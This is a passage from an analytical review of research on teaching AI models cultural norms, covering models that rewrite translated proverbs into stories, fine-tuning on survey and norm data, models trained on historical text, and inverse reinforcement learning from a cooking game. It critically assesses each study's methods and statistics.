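To measure changes in power, the researchers scored each character or thing in a story by how close its name was in meaning to words such as "leader" and "control", minus how close it was to words such as "weak" and "victim":

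power score = closeness to power words − closeness to weakness words

When a model received a translated proverb, the scores of those who acted stayed about the same, but those of the people acted upon fell. Translation could therefore make a norm about how the powerful should treat the weak look different, even if the story's moral stayed the same.

The study is a less reliable guide to how often such changes happen. Who acts changed in 96 percent of the story pairs examined, but those were the top 500 pairs on a score that rewarded this kind of change. The main prompt also asked for stories that were "modern, and culturally neutral", an odd choice for a study of culture, although a freer prompt gave similar patterns. It would have been useful to compare stories from two English wordings of the same proverb, since any change of wording might produce a new plot.

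The generated stories also did not always keep the proverb's lesson. The Arabic proverb "The dogs bark, but the caravan moves on" usually means to ignore critics. Prompted in Arabic, a model wrote about a man named Ahmed who rescues a puppy, which later protects his caravan and teaches him the value of unexpected companions. The German version, about a writer who keeps working despite distractions, is closer to the proverb. The researchers still present the two stories as sharing a lesson, and their program had given the pair a similarity of at least 0.85. No human judges checked the stories. This example is also a reason to be cautious about Wu and Piper's scores, which come from the same kind of measurement.

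Other studies have found that models repeat plots as well as lessons. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In most of them, somebody in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising a community event. A learner that studied these stories would conclude that people in nearly every country value tradition and community events above all else.

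Naming a tradition seems to help models imitate it. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 texts in the style of a Rajasthani epic, classical Tamil poetry or Bengali folk tales. On average, the texts resembled their own tradition more than the other two, but they also resembled one another more than Rathore expected from such different sources. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali appeared to make the results much less authentic, but this finding is doubtful because Rathore compared the texts with English translations of the originals, using a program built for English.

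### Keeping the disagreement

Suppose that 55 of a community's 100 members think the story of Jackal and the fish wagon teaches people to watch their goods, and 45 think it shows that tricking an outsider is fair. A learner that outputs only the most common moral would give the first one, just as it would if all 100 members agreed. An agent that relied on this output would be as confident about a disputed norm as about a settled one, and the 45 members in the minority would have no influence on its behaviour.

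Several methods in this field build in this loss. Fable benchmarks mark one moral as correct, and Frazier and colleagues dropped from their test sets items on which people disagreed. Imitating each country more closely may not fix the problem. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which used World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, found a trade-off between matching people's answers and keeping the imitated countries distinct.

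If a learner asks several models for a story's moral, the models' disagreements may not match the community's. The answers would at least vary somewhat. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found no sign that a group of frontier models was less varied in its medical priorities than a panel of physicians, though it notes that each patient would deal with only one model. But three models could give different answers about whether Jackal is clever or greedy, while the Khoekhoe disagreed about whether the driver counted as a neighbour.

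It would be better to collect morals from many community members and keep all of them, with some information about who gave each one. A man and a woman might disagree about the Zuni tale of the deserted husband for reasons that an average would hide. Some disagreements, however, come from careless reading or unclear stories rather than a disputed norm.

Researchers could separate these cases by asking each reader two questions: what the story teaches, and what most other people in the community would say it teaches. As in Krupka and Weber's experiment, they could pay readers for matching the most common answer to the second question. If readers disagreed on the first question but agreed on the second, they would share an expectation that many of them privately reject, much like the group Bicchieri describes. If they disagreed on both, the researchers could ask them again a few weeks later.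 Careless readers would probably change their answers, while those who really disagreed would mostly repeat theirs.

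## Language models trained on cultural narratives and old texts

Collecting the morals of stories from readers is slow. A developer might instead train a language model on a community's texts and hope it learns the norms from them. Researchers have tried this with descriptions of present-day cultures and with books and newspapers from earlier centuries. Another group trained agents on what people did in a game, without any texts.

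### Survey answers and written norms

Developers often adapt a model to a culture by training it on survey answers. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding descriptive text works better. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all small models by current standards. They trained a separate version of each model for each of ten cultures, defined by language and country, such as Greek, Korean and Bengali.

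The survey answers came from the World Values Survey. The researchers added Wikipedia articles about each region's customs and history, and NormAd, a collection of cultural norms illustrated with everyday situations. They call these sources narratives, but both are mostly modern descriptions. NormAd also states its norms outright, which a folktale rarely does. A good result would therefore show that a model can learn norms somebody has already written down.

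The test was to tell offensive messages from harmless ones in 68,607 labelled texts. (The researchers' sources seem to include Arabic, Chinese and Turkish collections of spam, so part of the test may have little to do with offence.) To see whether each version suited its own culture best, they calculated:

score for a culture = F1 of its own version / highest F1 of any version on that culture's test

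If the Korean version scores 30 on the Korean test and the Greek version scores 40, the Korean score is 0.75. The average over the ten cultures is a measure they call C-DIST. The table gives C-DIST, with the average F1 score in brackets:

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 (29.6) | 0.81 (39.2) | 0.92 (48.1) |
| NormAd only | 0.85 (38.4) | 0.79 (37.1) | 0.91 (48.3) |
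| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 (31.2) | 0.80 (37.3) | 0.90 (46.0) |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 (40.9) | 0.83 (40.0) | 0.94 (47.7) |
| All three | 0.76 (38.2) | 0.73 (37.9) | 0.86 (44.1) |

Adding NormAd to the survey raised C-DIST for all three models, though only Llama improved much. Adding Wikipedia lowered it slightly for Gemma and Qwen, and using all three sources lowered it further. The paper says narratives consistently make the versions more distinct, but its figures support this only for NormAd combined with the survey.

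C-DIST is also flawed, because a model whose ten versions all behaved identically would get a perfect 1, with every version tying for the best score on every test. Qwen's high figures could therefore mean that its ten versions match their cultures well or that they hardly differ from one another.

The small models were also sensitive to the choice of training data. On a test of general knowledge, Gemma scored 45 after training on the survey but only 8 after training on NormAd alone, probably because it had become worse at following instructions. With results this unstable, the safest conclusion is that explicit statements of norms helped one weak model a good deal.

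### Models of past centuries

Old stories may teach old morals. Researchers can study this using models trained on old documents, because most of the documents have dates. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, using 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts, and measured each model's values with 5,104 questions.

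Models of centuries far apart mostly gave less similar answers about worldview than models of neighbouring centuries. But the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers about basic moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. The researchers suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable.

A simpler explanation is that every model started as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. The researchers also used another modern model to clean the documents and translate older English into modern English. When a user asks the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, it answers that "in many monarchies" people consider the king appointed by God, which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval subject. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models had a limited ability to reflect historical values.

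Newer projects avoid this problem by training a model from scratch on text from before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) did something similar for Classical Chinese. Both papers focus mainly on whether the model's knowledge stops at the cutoff, which is easier to test than its morals.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. When the researchers prompted a small model with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model wrote in the style of a demographic report and made up contradictory figures. A neutral prompt about news from Warsaw produced a birth notice. The antisemitic text shows that the model had learned a way of writing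 that existed in print, but not how many Polish speakers agreed with it. The researchers also note that their prompt had named the topic.

### Moral judgements from before 1931

Talkie is the largest of these models with published moral judgements. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model. They turned old opinion-poll questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Each model had to complete the sentences with a verdict and a reason.

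The two models gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12 items. Talkie's reference answer called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". But the 12 items can't show how far morals in general have changed, because the researchers chose contested subjects and drew four of the items from a list ranked partly by how far public opinion had moved. They also had to make GPT-5.5 choose a side, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it commented on the question without choosing.

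For eight of the items, Yakura and colleagues could compare Talkie's verdict with the majority answer in an old Gallup poll. The two agreed on five. A coin would do at least that well 36 percent of the time:

P(5 or more of 8) = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 ≈ 0.36

Without abortion, where the poll asked about a specific case, the result is five of seven, and coin flips would do at least that well 23 percent of the time. The polls are also later than the text, some by more than thirty years, so public opinion may have changed in between. Talkie clearly differs from a current model, but there is little evidence that it matches what most people thought in 1930.

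People still treated Talkie's answers as evidence. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people in the United States and Britain talk to one of the two models and predict its verdicts. Before and after, they rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other group. Participants also lowered their ratings of how well people lived up to their values, though by less. The researchers point out that the texts mostly record what people wrote and expressed in public, not how they behaved. Many of the participants' questions were about women, race and sexuality, so they may have been judging kindness by the subjects on which the past looks worst.

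Talkie, too, was shaped by material from after its period. Some later text got past the filters, so the model can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. To train it to converse, Levine and colleagues first used old reference works with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and collections of fables. They then trained it on ratings from one present-day Claude model and on chats with another. They acknowledge that this feedback inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period.

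A cutoff also limits only how recent the text can be. One of the etiquette manuals was from 1859, so a model "from 1930" combines the manners of several generations. Folktales would be even harder to date, since a plot can be much older than the moral a teller attaches to it. The written record also overrepresents people who could read, write and get published. The folklorists who went looking for illiterate peasants recorded a quite different group.

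Training a model from scratch on folktales isn't practical because there are too few of them. Even at a generous 2,000 words each, Mitran and colleagues' 2,697 tales would come to about 5.4 million words, less than 0.2 percent of the Polish corpus. A developer would have to start with a modern model, as Qiu and colleagues did, and would then have trouble distinguishing between what the model learned from the tales and what it had learned before.

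### Learning generosity from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain what people did. The reward was based on the players' own choices, unlike the extra reward given to the 2021 agents steered by the comic-strip classifier, which reflected a magazine's standard of good behaviour.

The version that Oliveira and colleagues used assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more:

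probability of a course of action ∝ e^(total reward along it)

Suppose that a player holding an onion has only two options, to cook with it or to give it away. The researchers extracted 2,958 such episodes from the game, and players gave the onion away in 476. Ignoring everything else about the situation, the difference in reward would be:

reward for giving − reward for cooking = ln(476 / 2,482) ≈ −1.65

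The real program used a neural network that calculated the reward from 18 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the player's position and whether the other cook had an onion.

The players were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers chose these groups because earlier studies had described Latinos as more collectivist. Each player controlled a cook and earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered within a minute. The other cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions and signalled for help. A player could leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time.

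In the first round, Latino players gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players 0.14. The difference is statistically significant but modest. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports it as 0.40 standard deviations. If generosity followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino player would be more generous than a randomly chosen White player about 61 percent of the time. Ethnicity, gender, age and politics together explained only 8 percent of the variation.

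The researchers then trained one agent on each group's choices. The agent trained on Latino players placed a higher value on sharing compared with cooking, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. In a different task, an agent with a good income could give money to a poorer one, and the agent trained on Latino players donated more often.

This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because Oliveira and colleagues supplied the link between onions and money by hand. They decided that "the other agent has an onion" should count as "the other agent has the resource". They also didn't have people play the donation game, so it is unclear whether Latino and White players would differ in it. They recognise that if real players didn't match the agents, the agents would be culturally misaligned.

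### What conduct shows

The game recorded how often people helped when they lost points by doing so, which a story can't do. A tale in which a cook shares her last onion would be evidence that the community admires generosity, but it wouldn't show that players kept the onion about five times out of six. The researchers also had a record of each player's choices, so they could see how much members of the same group differed.

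But a choice alone doesn't show why a player made it. A player who kept every onion may have been selfish, thought that a fair contest meant no help, or not noticed the signal. The researchers didn't ask players what they believed or intended, and nobody could scold a player for being mean. In Bicchieri's terms, the agent could learn what to expect of people, but not what they expected of one another. An agent that watched the Ik hunters would similarly have missed their norm of sharing.

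Behavior also depends on recent experience. In the second round, the players used the harder kitchen, and the program helped a random half of them. When they all returned to the easier kitchen, those who had received help gave away about twice as many onions as before, while the others gave away about the same number. The gap between Latino and White players was no longer statistically significant. So part of what the method inferred to be a group's value may have been a response to circumstances that lasted only a minute.

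The way a situation is described can also change how people act in it. Oliveira and colleagues cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it as part of a local gift-giving tradition. An agent that saw only the moves would miss the reason for the change. Stories are useful here because they can show which traditions people connect with a situation.

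*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to separate what a cook wants from how much the cook cares about a partner. Its program learned from slightly antisocial cooks and could then imitate any chosen level of altruism. But the cooks were simulated, so the researchers already knew the right answers. With a real community, they would need to check the inferred values by asking people.

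### The missing experiment

The most direct test of the original proposal would be to train a model on one community's traditional tales and compare its judgements with that community's measured norms. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Talkie was trained on fables, but only as a small part of its conversation training, and Levine and colleagues didn't test which morals it learned from them.

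Two other studies come fairly close. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026) had language models answer survey questions in the role of characters from films, then compared the answers with those of real Americans between 1990 and 2019. One question was whether men should have more right than women to scarce jobs. The comparison is a proper outside check, but the stories are modern films and the survey records personal opinions. *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) asked models to find values hidden in conversations, five in each story. The researchers had generated the stories from survey statements, so they knew which values were there, whereas a study of folktales would have to find that out.

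The materials for a direct test exist. Eriksson and colleagues' survey measured everyday norms in many societies, and large collections of tales are available for some of the same countries. Researchers could give copies of one model the tales of different communities, remove the names of peoples and places, and have each copy predict every community's answers. They could then calculate:

gain from a community's own tales = accuracy with its own tales − average accuracy with other communities' tales

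Unlike C-DIST, this measure would be zero if all the copies behaved identically, and rules that every community shares would not raise it. Mitran and colleagues' collection averages only about 49 tales per country, few enough to fit in a single prompt for a current model, so a first attempt wouldn't require training.
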